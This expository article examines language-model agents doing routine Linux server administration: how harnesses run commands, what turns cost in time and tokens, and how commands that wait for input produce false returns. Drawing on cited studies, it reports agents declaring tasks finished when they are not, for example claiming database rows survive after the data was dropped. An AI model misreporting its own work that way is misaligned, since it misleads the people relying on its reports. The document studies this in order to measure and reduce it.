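# Reliability and efficiency of language-model agents in routine system administration

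## What a routine administration task is and how an agent carries it out

System administration is the work of setting up and maintaining computers. Administrators install software, change its settings, create user accounts, restart programs that have stopped and clear full disks. On a Linux server they do almost all of this by typing commands, and language models have been doing the same since about 2023. An agent here is a language model that works in a loop, issuing a command and reading the result before issuing the next, until it declares the task finished. Agents often complete ordinary administration tasks, but take more steps than a skilled person would. They sometimes report success when the machine is not in the state the user wanted.

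### What counts as routine

About 331,500 people in the United States worked as administrators in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Network and Computer Systems Administrators*. Their duties include installing software, adding users, assigning permissions and making upgrades. They are increasingly automating the routine part of this work, so an agent is often an alternative to a script as well as to a person.

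Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux to businesses, gives a more detailed list in its practical exam for administrators. Candidates must install and remove packages (bundles of software that a system tool fetches and unpacks), edit text files, create users and groups, set file permissions, start and stop services, schedule jobs, manage disks and reboot. The list does not name freeing disk space, but it is the same kind of task. One rule applies to the whole exam: "configurations must persist after reboot without intervention".

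In a routine administration task, the person asking knows in advance what state the machine should end up in, and well-known commands can produce that state. Finding out why a server crashes every Tuesday is also administration, but it isn't routine because nobody can write down the steps in advance. A postcondition is a checkable statement of what must be true of the machine at the end of the task, such as "Port 8080 returns the site's front page."

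Routine work can take more than a command or two. *TerminalWorld* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,530 test tasks made from terminal sessions that developers had recorded and published. System administration (services, users, disks, booting) makes up 12.5 percent of the tasks, and the reference solutions in that category average 15.6 commands, compared with 12.0 overall. People mostly publish such recordings to demonstrate something, so everyday chores probably take fewer commands.

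### The shell and its vocabulary

A shell is a program that reads a line of text, interprets it as a command and runs it. Bash is the usual shell on Linux. In the line `apt-get install -y nginx`, `apt-get` is the program that installs packages on Debian and Ubuntu, and `install` is the action. The `-y` is a flag, which changes the program's behaviour, in this case by answering yes to the usual questions. The last word, `nginx`, is the name of the package.

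When the shell runs this line, the operating system creates a process, which is a running copy of the program with its own ID number. The process reads from standard input, writes results to standard output and writes error messages to standard error. For a person at a keyboard, all three channels connect to the terminal window. An agent has no keyboard, so a program that waits for a reply on standard input may wait a long time.

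When a process ends, it returns a number called its exit status. By convention, 0 means success and any other number means failure, but the status reflects only what the programmer chose to check. For example, the search tool `grep` returns 1 when it finds no matches, which may be the result the administrator wanted.

Some programs, such as web servers, have to run all the time. Most Linux systems leave these to the service manager systemd, which starts them at boot and keeps track of them afterwards. The command `systemctl start nginx` starts the nginx web server immediately, while `systemctl enable nginx` sets it to start at boot but doesn't start it now. If an administrator runs only the first command, the site will be down after the next reboot.

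A command is idempotent if running it several times leaves the machine in the same state as running it once. Overwriting a configuration file with fixed contents is idempotent, but appending a line to the file is not, because a second run leaves two copies of the line. Idempotence matters for agents because they often retry commands. It has little to do with exit status. For example, trying to create a user who already exists fails with an error but leaves the machine unchanged.

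### One turn of the loop

The model, the harness, the machine and the task are easily confused. The model produces text and has no direct connection to the server. The harness is the program around the model that runs its commands, sets time limits and determines how much of the output the model sees. The machine is the Linux system with its files, processes and permissions, and the changes that commands make to it persist. The task is the instruction and the end state that the person wants. *Terminal Agents*, a survey of the field (Bin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), makes similar distinctions and attributes an agent's behaviour to all the parts jointly.

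Suppose a model has just written a configuration file for a web server. The next turn goes like this:

1. The harness sends the model its context: the instruction, a description of the available tools and the text of the earlier turns. In the basic design the model has no other memory of what it has done.
2. The model writes a tool call, which is a request to the harness. Here it is the shell command `nginx -t`, which tests the configuration.
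3. The harness launches the command on the machine and waits until the process ends or a time limit runs out.
4. The harness collects the output and the exit status, shortens the output if it is long, and adds the result to the context.

The model then receives the longer context and either writes another tool call or declares the task finished. A turn is one call to the model, together with its tool calls and their results. The trajectory is the full record of turns on a task.

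*AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) gives models a worked example of how one command's result guides the choice of the next. The task is to count the files in `/etc`. The agent first runs `ls /etc`, but the harness truncates the long list, so the agent then counts the entries with `ls -1 /etc | wc -l` and answers 220. The truncation added a turn. The count also includes subdirectories, so the answer is arguably wrong, and nothing in the loop would reveal the error.

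Harnesses differ widely in what they return. In *Local LLMs for NL2Bash*, for example, Jacobs, Lapon and Naessens (2026) returned the standard output and exit status, cut the text off at 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and ended each attempt after three turns.

Terminus 2, the reference agent of the benchmark Terminal-Bench, types into a terminal much as a person would. *Terminal-World* (2026), a separate work from the similarly named TerminalWorld, reproduces its prompt. The model writes an analysis, a plan and a batch of keystrokes, with a number of seconds to wait after each command. The keystrokes go to a terminal session that *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) describes as persistent. The model then receives the text on the terminal. It therefore sees an exit status only if some command prints it, and if the wait is too short, it sees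 the output of a job that is still running.

The harness can affect how many turns an agent takes more than how many tasks it solves. Chu and colleagues ran Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same 200 tasks in two harnesses. The model averaged 10.6 turns in Terminus 2 and 41.5 in Google's Gemini CLI, and solved nearly the same share of tasks in both. Terminus 2 accepts several commands per turn, so part of the gap may come from how turns are counted.

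In all these designs, the model can end the task by declaring it complete. A benchmark then runs its own tests, but on an ordinary server the work is checked only if somebody has arranged it. A false success is a claim of completion that fails verification.

### The example: a web server on port 8080

Take an Ubuntu server with a finished web page in the directory `/srv/site`. The instruction is to install the web server nginx, serve the site on port 8080 (a port is a numbered address for network connections on a machine) and have it start at boot. An administrator with full rights could type this:

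```
apt-get update
DEBIAN_FRONTEND=noninteractive apt-get install -y nginx
echo 'server { listen 8080; root /srv/site; }' > /etc/nginx/conf.d/site.conf
nginx -t
systemctl enable nginx
systemctl restart nginx
curl -fsS http://localhost:8080/
```

The first two lines refresh the package list and install nginx without prompting. The third writes the configuration, and `nginx -t` tests it before it takes effect. The `systemctl` lines enable the service at boot and start it with the new settings. The last line requests the page and exits with a non-zero status if the server refuses the connection or returns an error. An agent could send all seven lines in a single tool call, joined so that if one fails, the rest don't run.

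On Ubuntu, installing the nginx package normally starts the service immediately with the default settings. Running `systemctl start nginx` afterward would change nothing and return 0 because the service is already running, and port 8080 would stay closed. A command that exits with status 0 without doing what the task needed is called a false return. Using `restart` instead avoids the problem here because it makes nginx read the new configuration file.

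The table below gives a longer route to the same end. It is invented for illustration, and no agent produced it.

| Turn | Command | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `cat /etc/os-release; which nginx` | Ubuntu; no nginx found |
| 2 | `apt-get install nginx` | Prints a yes-or-no question and waits; time limit reached after 120 seconds |
| 3 | `apt-get install -y nginx` | Error: process 2114 holds the package lock |
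| 4 | `pgrep -a apt-get` | The stalled installer is still running |
| 5 | `kill 2114; sleep 2; apt-get install -y nginx` | Installed; exit status 0 |
| 6 | Write `site.conf` as above | Exit status 0 |
| 7 | `nginx -g 'daemon off;' > /tmp/nginx.log 2>&1 &` | Returns at once; exit status 0 |
| 8 | `sleep 5; curl -I localhost:8080` | Connection refused |
| 9 | `sleep 10; curl -I localhost:8080` | Connection refused |
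| 10 | `cat /tmp/nginx.log` | Port 80 is already in use |
| 11 | `systemctl restart nginx` | Exit status 0 |
| 12 | `systemctl status nginx` | Active (running) |
| 13 | `curl -I localhost:8080` | 200 OK |
| 14 | `ss -ltn` | Something is listening on port 8080 |
| 15 | `systemctl is-enabled nginx` | Enabled |

In turns 5, 6 and 11, the agent installs, configures and restarts the server. In the other twelve, it looks around, waits, runs checks or cleans up after turn 2. Turn 7 is the most misleading. The `&` at the end of the command starts nginx as a background process, which can keep running after the tool call returns, and the exit status of 0 means only that the shell launched it. This copy of nginx failed a few seconds later because the package had already started another copy, which held port 80. Even if the manual start had succeeded, nginx would not have restarted after a reboot. If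 the agent had stopped after turn 7 and announced that the site was up, it would have reported a false success. In turns 8 and 9, the agent polls, meaning that it repeatedly checks whether something is ready.

Both routes leave the site in the same working order, so a test that checks only the final state would pass both. Chu and colleagues found similar extra length in real trajectories when they compared the commands of eight models with the reference solutions. Most runs, including successful ones, used more commands than the reference, and failed runs exceeded it by more than successful runs did. The comparison somewhat favors the humans, since the references come from planned demonstrations with the typing errors and false starts removed.

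### From single commands to terminal agents

The earliest work in this line had no loop. For *NL2Bash*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2018) collected 9,305 pairs of an English sentence and a one-line Bash command that does what the sentence describes. Their best system produced a fully correct command for 36 percent of the test sentences. Three freelancers judged correctness, and the researchers left testing the commands by running them to later work. The collection contains little administration in the sense used here. The file-search tool `find` occurs 6,268 times in it, and the researchers removed `sudo`, the prefix that runs a command with administrator rights.

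*InterCode* (Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2023) adapted 200 of these commands into tasks in a disposable Linux environment and showed the model the output of each command it ran. GPT-4, then among the strongest models, solved 34.0 percent with a single attempt and 48.5 percent with up to ten turns. In the ten-turn setup, the loop stopped as soon as the scoring program counted the task as solved, which is help that no agent has on a real server. The older gpt-3.5-turbo solved 46.5 percent under the same arrangement but only 20.5 percent when it had to decide when it was done, though the prompt also differed. Yang and colleagues also saw models repeat earlier actions in late turns.

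AgentBench, from the same year, came closer to an administrator's daily work. In its 144 operating-system tasks, a model has eight rounds to answer a question about a machine or to change it, for instance by making files read-only. Scripts then check the outcome. GPT-4 did best, with 42.4 percent. The tasks also had flaws. A later edition, Inspect Evals' *AgentBench*, corrects a reference command that counted users in exactly four groups instead of at least four. These scores are too old to show what agents can do in 2026.

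Tasks then grew longer. *LifelongAgentBench* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) has 500 operating-system tasks of nine to twelve commands each, which draw on skills such as managing users and monitoring processes. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks across several fields, including system administration. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) explains that each task comes with an instruction, a container (an isolated Linux environment), a set of tests and a reference solution. Early agent frameworks such as SWE-agent and OpenHands wrapped the shell in a fixed set of structured actions. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI later let the model type any command.

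Bin and colleagues call systems "terminal agents" if they make progress mainly by running commands, reading the output and changing the state of a machine. They propose three tests: running commands must be the main way the work advances, the results must shape later actions, and removing the terminal must change the core of the work. The tests apply to a particular job rather than to a product. A chatbot that writes an nginx installation script for a person to paste in does not qualify because it never receives the script's output, but the same model qualifies once a harness runs the script and returns the output for it to act on.

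## Where the running time and the money go

An agent's model and its machine are rarely busy at the same time. While the model writes a command, the server has nothing to do for the agent, and while the command runs, the model waits. The running time of a task is therefore a simple sum:

```
T = S + (m1 + c1) + (m2 + c2) + ... + (mN + cN)
```

Here S is the start-up time (creating a container, for instance), N is the number of turns, and m and c are the model time and command time of each turn. Command time includes any time the harness spends passing results along or waiting for a person to approve a command. The sum is too high if a command keeps running in the background while the model continues working.

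Model time depends mostly on how much the model writes. In *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) analyzed one coding run and found that the time to generate a reply rose with its length, while the time to process input rose with the amount of newly added text and, slowly, with the size of the context. In separate tests, DeepSeek-V4-Pro generated 21 tokens per second and the smaller V4-Flash 51, so a 300-token reply would take about 14 seconds with the first and 6 with the second. The reply includes any reasoning before the command. OpenAI and Anthropic charge for that reasoning even though they hide it from users, as *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026) points out.

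### Why long runs read so many tokens

Providers charge separately for input tokens, which the model reads, and output tokens, which it writes. The harness sends the whole context again at every turn. Let C be the size of the context at the first turn and g the number of tokens that each turn adds, counting both the model's reply and the command's result. The model reads C tokens at turn 1, C + g at turn 2 and C + (N−1)g at turn N. Over the whole run this comes to:

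```
input tokens = N*C + g*N*(N-1)/2
```

The second term grows with the square of N because the model rereads the text from turn 1 in all N−1 later turns, the text from turn 2 in N−2 turns, and so on. Doubling the number of turns doubles both the amount of text to reread and the average number of times each piece is reread. The second term becomes larger than the first once N exceeds 1 + 2C/g.

For the nginx task, assume that C is 5,000 tokens and g is 1,000, of which the model writes 300 and the command prints 700. Most of the starting context would be the harness's instructions. The text for the tools takes up little of it. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists 286 tokens for the text that enables tool use on Claude Opus 5.5, and 325 for the definition of the shell tool on the slightly older Opus 5.

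A direct run of five turns (look around, install, configure, restart and test, report) then uses 35,000 input tokens. The fifteen-turn route in the earlier table uses 180,000, and a run of 25 turns uses 425,000, about twelve times as much as the five-turn run. With these numbers, the squared term accounts for most of the input after turn 11.

Real turns vary in length. Installing a package can print pages of text, while `systemctl restart` normally prints nothing. A long result also costs more if it arrives early, because every later turn includes it again. Measurements still fit the general picture. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that coding agents used about 3,500 times as many tokens as a model answering a single reasoning question, and that input tokens drove the cost. The paper says input grows exponentially, but adding a steady amount per turn makes it grow quadratically,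 which is much slower.

Chang and colleagues report an extreme case from a coding agent in commercial use, where the model read 166,721 tokens at step 261 of a session to write a reply of 151 tokens. Harnesses limit the growth of the history by compaction, which replaces it with a summary that the model writes. Chang and colleagues recorded 3,170 compactions, which took 156 seconds on average. A task as short as the nginx installation should never need compaction.

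### What prompt caching changes

Most of the input at each turn is identical to the input at the turn before, so prompt caching can reduce repeated work. As OpenAI explains in its caching guide, a model computes intermediate values for every token it reads, and the provider can store these values and reuse them when the next request begins with the same text. The harness still sends the full input, but the provider charges less for the repeated part.

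Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists three input prices for Claude Opus 5.5. Ordinary input costs $4 per million tokens, writing to the cache costs $5, and reading from the cache costs $0.20. If the agent only ever adds text to the end of the context, it pays the write price once for each token and the read price from then on. The input of an N-turn run then splits into two parts:

```
written to the cache:  C + (N-1)*g
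read from the cache:   (N-1)*C + g*(N-1)*(N-2)/2
```

The squared term remains, but on this model it is now charged at one twentieth of the ordinary price. Caching also shortens model time, because the model doesn't reprocess the old text. It doesn't change how long the model takes to write a reply or how long a command runs, and the old text still takes up room in the context.

Prompt caching works only when the start of a prompt exactly matches an earlier one, from the first token. A harness that puts the current time at the top of its instructions therefore loses the cache at every turn. Switching models partway through a task loses it once, according to Anthropic's *prompt caching* guide for Claude Code users. After compaction, the provider must also process the shortened history afresh.

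Waiting can be expensive too. Anthropic's default cache lasts five minutes from the start of the last request that used it, so it expires during a six-minute installation. If this happened just before turn 20 of the nginx run on Opus 5.5, the model would have to process all 24,000 tokens again, and the input for that turn would cost 12 cents instead of about one. Anthropic also sells a one-hour cache with a higher write price ($8 per million tokens on this model), and OpenAI's current models keep the cache for at least 30 minutes by default.

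Chang and colleagues analyzed one day of production data from a coding agent, covering 35,037 sessions, and estimate that expired caches caused 31.5 percent of the total cost at Claude Opus 4.6 prices. The cache also lasted five minutes there, and 59.4 percent of the sessions lost it at least once. Many of the pauses in these sessions came from people reading, approving or thinking about their next instruction. An unattended administration task has fewer such pauses, so its cache would expire mainly during slow commands.

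### The nginx task at current prices

The table shows what the two runs would cost at Anthropic's list prices of December 2026 if each model needed the same number of tokens and the cache never expired.

| Model | 5 turns, no caching | 25 turns, no caching | 5 turns, with caching | 25 turns, with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.004 | $0.046 | $0.002 | $0.011 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.17 | $1.85 | $0.08 | $0.37 |
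| Claude Fable 5.2 | $0.34 | $3.70 | $0.16 | $0.67 |

Without caching, the longer run costs about eleven times as much as the short one on every model. With caching it costs between four and five and a half times as much, close to the ratio of the turns, because re-reading cached tokens adds little to the bill. In the cached 25-turn run on Opus 5.5, reading 396,000 tokens from the cache costs 8 cents, while writing 29,000 tokens to it costs 14.5 cents and the 7,500 output tokens cost 15 cents. On this model, re-reading becomes the largest part of a turn's price only after turn 27, and would exceed half of it only after turn 52.

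Other providers' prices give similar results. OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list has GPT-6.2 Astra at the same rates as Fable 5.2 except for cache reads, which cost $0.40 per million tokens, so the cached 25-turn run would cost $0.75. The choice of model affects cost more than the number of turns does here, since 25 turns on Haiku 5.5 cost far less than five on Opus 5.5. However, these are prices per attempt, and a cheaper model can cost more per pass if it fails more often.

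The machine may also cost money. Anthropic charges $0.08 per hour of running time for agents that it hosts, or a little over a cent for ten minutes. An agent working on a server that the owner already pays for adds no such charge. By contrast, Chang and colleagues estimated that rented machines with graphics processors accounted for more than 99 percent of the cost in an application that ran machine-learning experiments.

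### Measurements of running agents

In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) timed 144 runs of Claude Code on SWE-rebench, a collection of programming tasks from real software projects. They used Claude Haiku 4.5, over the internet, for 33 tasks and GLM-4.7-Flash, on a graphics processor in their own machine, for 111, including the same 33. Each run had its own container on a 24-core computer, with no limit on processor time or memory. Runs averaged 5.8 minutes with Haiku and 10.8 minutes with GLM.

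The model accounted for 40 to 45 percent of the total time, start-up for 31 to 48 percent and tool calls for 13 to 24 percent. The paper's headline figure is that 55 to 60 percent of the time was spent outside the model, and most of that was start-up. Most of the start-up time went into preparing container images of 3 to 17 gigabytes. Excluding start-up, tool calls took an average of 20 percent of the time with Haiku and 35 percent with GLM, and from 0 to 86 percent in individual tasks.

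Nearly all the tool time went to shell commands, which averaged four to six seconds each. Test suites used the most, and package installation took about a tenth. At least 85 percent of the runs with each model contained three or more shell calls in a row that ran the same test command. Zheng and colleagues count these as retries and estimate that they took 7 percent of execution time with Haiku and 21 percent with GLM. Some of these repeats are probably ordinary programming, in which a developer edits the code and tests it again. Times also varied between attempts at the same task, with three runs taking 402, 222 and 259 seconds.

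Chang and colleagues ran a broader study of ten applications, including a document search system, a web browsing agent, an agent that operates a desktop and several coding agents. In controlled tests covering 4,641 requests and 118,274 tool calls, they recorded the time of every model call and tool call. In five of the ten applications, something other than the model dominated the critical path, the chain of steps that determines when the task ends. The desktop accounted for more than 70 percent of the time in one of these applications, and machine-learning experiments accounted for 90 percent in another.

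Neither study measured system administration on its own. The closest of the ten applications is the agent Codex on Terminal-Bench, which mixes administration tasks with many others. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026) found that tool calls took 48 percent of the time for the Hermes Agent harness on Terminal-Bench 2, the highest share among the combinations of harness and task it tested. The lowest was 13 percent. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) puts the share of local shell commands at 39 percent on average across three coding benchmarks.

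The model's share can also be close to 100 percent. *JS²* (2026) measured a share of 99.87 percent on a set of short programming problems, where the only tool call ran a small piece of generated code. On web search tasks, the model's share was 60 to 72 percent.

*TraceLab* (2026) covers 253,391 tool calls from Codex in use, totaling 418 hours. The tool that starts a shell command accounted for 98 of those hours. Another 315 hours were spent in a tool that sends input to a running command and collects its latest output. Agents also use that tool to wait, so much of the command time probably came from a minority of slow commands. Around 19 percent of the total time fell outside the commands. *TraceLab* attributes part of this overhead to approvals, but the overhead was small for most calls, with a median of 0.13 seconds.

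### What carries over to installs and restarts

The time percentages from coding tasks don't apply well to server administration. The container start-up that took a third or more of the time in AgentCgroup disappears when the agent connects to a machine that is already running. Administration also has no equivalent of the long test suites. Package installation can be the longest step on a fresh server, but it took only about one or two percent of total time in the AgentCgroup runs, probably because the container images already held most of the software each project needed.

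The wide range of command times within a task does carry over. In one coding run that Chang and colleagues traced, a `pip install` (which installs Python packages) took 171 times as long as an edit with the text tool `sed`. The nginx task also mixes quick and slow commands. Writing the configuration, testing it and requesting the page should each take about a second or less, and restarting nginx is usually quick too, so nearly all the time in those turns is model time, as it was in the short programming problems. The installation is nearly all command time, and how long it takes depends on the package, the network and the machine.

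Chang and colleagues tested how the machine affects running time, using an installation task from Terminal-Bench. They ran eight copies at once, first with 16 processors reserved for each and then with all 128 shared among them. The total processing power was the same, but sharing raised the average time from 54 to 66 seconds, a delay that changing the model would not have removed.

The token formula carries over more directly because it depends only on how the harness builds the context. Providers report the input, cached and output tokens of every request, so an administrator can replace the assumed values of C and g with figures from their own agent's logs.

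### A faster model or fewer turns

Suppose installing nginx takes four minutes because the package server is slow, the commands in every other turn take one second, and the model takes ten seconds per turn. The server is already running, so start-up time is zero. The five-turn run then takes 294 seconds and the 25-turn run takes 514.

According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, a fast mode runs the model up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price per token. At the full speedup, model time falls from ten seconds per turn to four. The short run then takes 264 seconds, only 10 percent less, because the installation still takes 240 seconds. The long run takes 364 seconds, still longer than five turns at normal speed, and its token price doubles.

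In this example, each quick turn that the agent avoids shortens the run by eleven seconds and removes C + (N−1)g input tokens, which is 29,000 for a run that would otherwise have 25 turns. If all turns add the same amount of text, the token saving doesn't depend on which turn is avoided. An early turn has a shorter context than a late one, but the model must reread the text it adds in more of the later turns. On Fable 5.2 at normal speed, one turn fewer saves about 3 cents with caching and 24 cents without it. A status check that returns no new information costs as much as any other turn of the same length.

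Joining two commands in one tool call saves one round trip to the provider and one reading of the context. It saves less than leaving a command out, because the model still writes both commands and both results still enter the context. The model also can't look at the first result before the second command runs. This hardly matters for `nginx -t` followed by a restart, because the shell can skip the restart if the test returns a non-zero exit status. It matters more when the second command depends on something the model has to read in the first one's output, such as which process is using port 80.

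## Commands that stop and wait for an answer

In turn 2 of the longer nginx route, `apt-get install nginx` printed a yes-or-no question, and two minutes passed because nobody was there to answer. Agents mostly assume that each tool call returns within a bounded time with the requested action finished, which *RECEIPT* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls the return assumption. A program that needs an answer before it acts can break either half of this assumption, by never returning or by returning at once without having acted.

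Programs that stop and wait for an answer are common in administration. Package managers ask for confirmation before installing or removing software. `git`, which tracks versions of files, may ask for a password or open a text editor for a message. `ssh-keygen`, which creates login keys, asks for a passphrase.

### What a program reads when nobody replies

The harness sets up an input connection whenever it launches a command. If the input is closed, a program that tries to read a reply immediately gets an end of file, meaning that no more data will come. Some programs then stop with an error, and others continue with a default answer. If the input is an open pipe, a channel the harness could write to but doesn't, the program hangs waiting for a reply until something ends it.

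More programs hang when they run in a terminal where nobody is typing, because some commands ask questions only when they detect a terminal. According to the GNU manual, `rm` without options asks before deleting a write-protected file only if standard input is a terminal. Password prompts often read directly from the terminal instead of standard input.

The harm from closed input depends on the command's default answer. `rm -i` asks about each file and skips it unless the answer is yes. `docker system prune` deletes unused containers and images after a prompt that, in Docker's reference, ends in `[y/N]`, where the capital letter marks No as the default. With closed input, both commands delete nothing and return status 0, so both are false returns.

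When its input is closed, `ssh-keygen` continues without an answer and writes a key with no passphrase. OpenBSD's *ssh-keygen* manual allows an empty passphrase. If the instruction called for a protected key, this is also a false return, although Yang and colleagues classify it separately, among programs that act without the usual confirmation.

A false return concerns a single command, but it can lead to a false success, in which the agent's final claim about the task is wrong. For example, an agent that has to free disk space might run `docker system prune`, see status 0 and report that the disk is clean. If it had compared the free space before and after, it would have noticed the problem and could have tried again. False successes also occur where no shell is involved. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, applies the term to customer-service agents that announce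 a refund when the database has no record of one.

False returns can also happen when the harness alters a command before it reaches the program. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a companion study of Windows sessions, found that Claude Code's shell tool changed 12.0 percent of the calls that contained code, escape sequences or long text. When the change affected backslashes, the wrong action ran without any reported error in 80.7 percent of cases. Some of these changes come from Git Bash, a Windows version of the shell, so the figures don't apply to a Linux server.

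### When the next command becomes the answer

A persistent terminal such as the one in Terminus 2 adds a different danger, because the harness types the next keystrokes in the batch when the model's chosen wait for a command ends, even if the command hasn't finished. The agent's instructions, reprinted in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026), tell the model to batch only commands that should finish almost instantly, but a model that doesn't foresee a question will expect the command to finish that quickly.

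In one of Yang and colleagues' test tasks, a script has to add a column to a database without changing the existing rows, but it stops to ask whether it should rebuild the database. Over a connection with closed input, the script took its default, dropped the database and returned 0, and the agent reported that the rows "are still present". With an ordinary terminal, the script waited 30 seconds and hit the time limit. In Terminus 2, the model had already queued `cd ..`, which moves up one directory. The script read those characters as its answer and rebuilt the database.

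The sample code in Anthropic's *bash tool* guide has a similar weakness. It writes every command into one open pipe, which bash shares with the programs it starts. A program waiting for a reply could read the next command as the reply. The guide lists password prompts and the editor `vim` among the things the tool can't handle.

### What 158 commands did without a reply

Yang and colleagues assembled 158 invocations of 77 programs, each meant to open a prompt, an editor or a pager (a program that shows long text one screen at a time). Most ran on Ubuntu 24.04, and 33 ran on Windows. They ran each invocation three times with each type of input connection, for up to eight seconds, and then checked whether the requested action had happened. The totals differ between connections because the Windows invocations were not run with a terminal and a few others gave no usable result.

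| Outcome | Closed input (156) | Open pipe (157) | Terminal (125) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hangs | 14 | 101 | 123 |
| Fails with a non-zero status | 81 | 35 | 0 |
| Returns 0 without acting | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Acts without confirmation | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| Finishes normally | 31 | 13 | 2 |

With closed input, 11.5 percent of the invocations were false returns, meaning that the command returned 0 without acting. A little over half failed with a non-zero status, which gives the agent a reason to look again. Ten of the 47 commands that asked for confirmation gave false returns, but none of the 32 that asked for a password or other credential did. All 13 pagers finished normally, since they only had to print their text.

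These percentages come from commands chosen because they prompt for input, so they don't measure the failure rate of ordinary shell commands. They also don't depend on any language model. A person's script that runs `rm -i` with closed input would get the same misleading exit status of zero.

Commands that ask about configuration files usually belong in the failing group. `dpkg`, the program that unpacks software on Debian and Ubuntu, stops an upgrade to ask what to do when a new package version would replace a configuration file that the administrator has modified (Hertzog, 2010). Launchpad's *package base-files 11ubuntu5.5 failed to install/upgrade* (2022) records an Ubuntu upgrade that ended with "end of file on stdin at conffile prompt". The nginx example avoids this question by adding a new file, `site.conf`. If an agent edited the packaged `nginx.conf` instead, the installation would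 work, but a later upgrade could stop at this prompt.

### How eight harnesses launch a command

To find out which connection agents get, Yang and colleagues installed eight harnesses on Ubuntu and sent them commands from a script that stood in for the model. The table gives the results for a harness that a person starts from a terminal.

| Harness | Input connection | At the time limit |
|---|---|---|
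| Claude Code | Closed | Moves the command to the background after 120 s |
| Codex CLI | Closed | Returns to the model after 10 s |
| Gemini CLI | Its own terminal | Sends SIGTERM after 300 s of inactivity |
| OpenCode | Closed | Sends SIGTERM after 120 s |
| mini-SWE-agent | The user's terminal | Sends SIGKILL after 30 s |
| Goose | Closed, with the user's terminal still attached | No limit |
| Aider | Its own terminal | No limit |
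| Terminus 2 | A terminal multiplexer, which keeps a session open | No limit |

When run without an attached terminal, seven of the eight harnesses close the input of an ordinary command, and only Terminus 2 keeps a terminal open. An administrator who tries out a task in Gemini CLI by hand and then schedules it to run overnight may therefore change the input connection without knowing it. A command that hung waiting for an answer during the trial could return 0 or fail in the overnight run.

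The connection can also change within a session. Claude Code supplies an open pipe if the command contains a here-document, a block of embedded text often used to write configuration files. In the work sessions that Yang and colleagues studied, 18.5 percent of Claude Code's Bash calls contained one. So if a model writes `site.conf` with a here-document and upgrades nginx in the same tool call, the upgrade could hang when it prompts for input instead of reading end of file.

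Time limits also affect what happens to a waiting command. According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, Claude Code's default limit is two minutes, and the model can request up to ten. At the limit, the harness moves most commands to the background and notes this in the result it gives the model, but it stops commands that contain `git`.

Giving the agent a terminal helps when a user is present. Zahavi and Wotherspoon (2025) announced in *Say hello to a new level of interactivity in Gemini CLI* that Google's harness could run editors and interactive `git` commands inside its own terminal, so users no longer had to leave Gemini CLI to use them. An unattended agent benefits less because it has to recognize that a command is waiting for input before it can respond.

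### Waits in recorded agent runs

Yang and colleagues searched 89,047 public trajectories from Terminal-Bench 2.0, SWE-rebench and SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repair. They found 1,345 calls that waited for input. Of these, 339 were waiting for the same confirmation, which the tool Corepack requires before it downloads the package manager pnpm. Another 127 were `git` commands waiting for a password, a user name, confirmation of a server's identity or a key press in a pager.

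Two of the three collections together contain about 2.4 million shell calls, so fewer than one call in 1,700 visibly waited. The count misses commands that ask a question after the harness has closed the input, because they produce an error or a false return instead of waiting.

The researchers also replayed 123 distinct cases from Terminal-Bench in which a command had stopped to wait for an answer, using the original containers. The command waited again in 70 cases. Closing the input ended the wait in all 70, and 41 of those commands returned 0, the exit status for success. Twelve of the 41 had not done their work, and six others had printed a failure. The exit status did not show those six failures because each command piped its output to a second program, and the shell by default reports only the last program's status.

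In the benchmark tasks where waits recurred, the requested action never required confirmation. An agent could often get past the wait and still complete the task, so the existing scores are weak evidence of how agents cope when the question matters.

### Paired tasks with and without a question

To measure that, Yang and colleagues wrote 25 pairs of tasks covering jobs such as cleanup, deployment, database migration and key handling. The two tasks in each pair have the same instruction and the same hidden test of the final state, but in the trap version, one small change makes the required program ask a question. For example, one trap replaces the `-exec` option of `find`, which runs an action on each file, with `-ok`, which asks first. Another trap uses an alias, a shell shortcut that replaces one command with another, to turn `rm -f` into `rm -i`.

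The agent mini-SWE-agent attempted the first 15 pairs three times with each of five open models, for a total of 225 trap runs per launch condition. The table includes Receipt, the researchers' own repair.

| Launch condition | Tasks solved | False successes | Median time | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed input | 153 | 34 | 53 s | 4.4 million |
| Plain terminal | 158 | 28 | 105 s | 10.4 million |
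| Receipt | 176 | 9 | 62 s | 7.9 million |

At the plain terminal, the trap runs used 2.9 times as many tokens as the versions without a question and took 2.6 times as long in total. Closed input used the fewest tokens, partly because an agent that doesn't notice a skipped action has no reason to continue. It used about 29,000 tokens per solved task, compared with 66,000 at the terminal and 45,000 with Receipt. The paper's headline saving of 24.4 percent is for Receipt compared with the plain terminal. Receipt used about 80 percent more tokens than closed input.

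Runs with receipt used more tokens than runs with closed input, but they solved 23 more tasks and produced 25 fewer false successes. The number of runs that failed without claiming success barely changed, from 38 with closed input to 40 with receipt.

The input connection also changed the models' ranking. With three more models added, Llama-3.3-70B ranked seventh of eight with closed input and third at a plain terminal. It solved 25 of 45 trap runs with closed input and 32 at the terminal, and its false successes fell from 14 to 4. The change in rank somewhat exaggerates the improvement, since only four solved runs separated second place from fifth at the terminal. Still, if a benchmark doesn't fix the input connection, a model's apparent advantage could come from the harness.

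### How Receipt recognizes a wait

Receipt keeps the command's input open but sends no reply, so a program that prompts for an answer waits instead of taking its default. Receipt then has to distinguish that program from one that is busy or waiting for something else. It can't do this from output alone, because a long computation may print nothing for minutes and some programs wait without printing a question.

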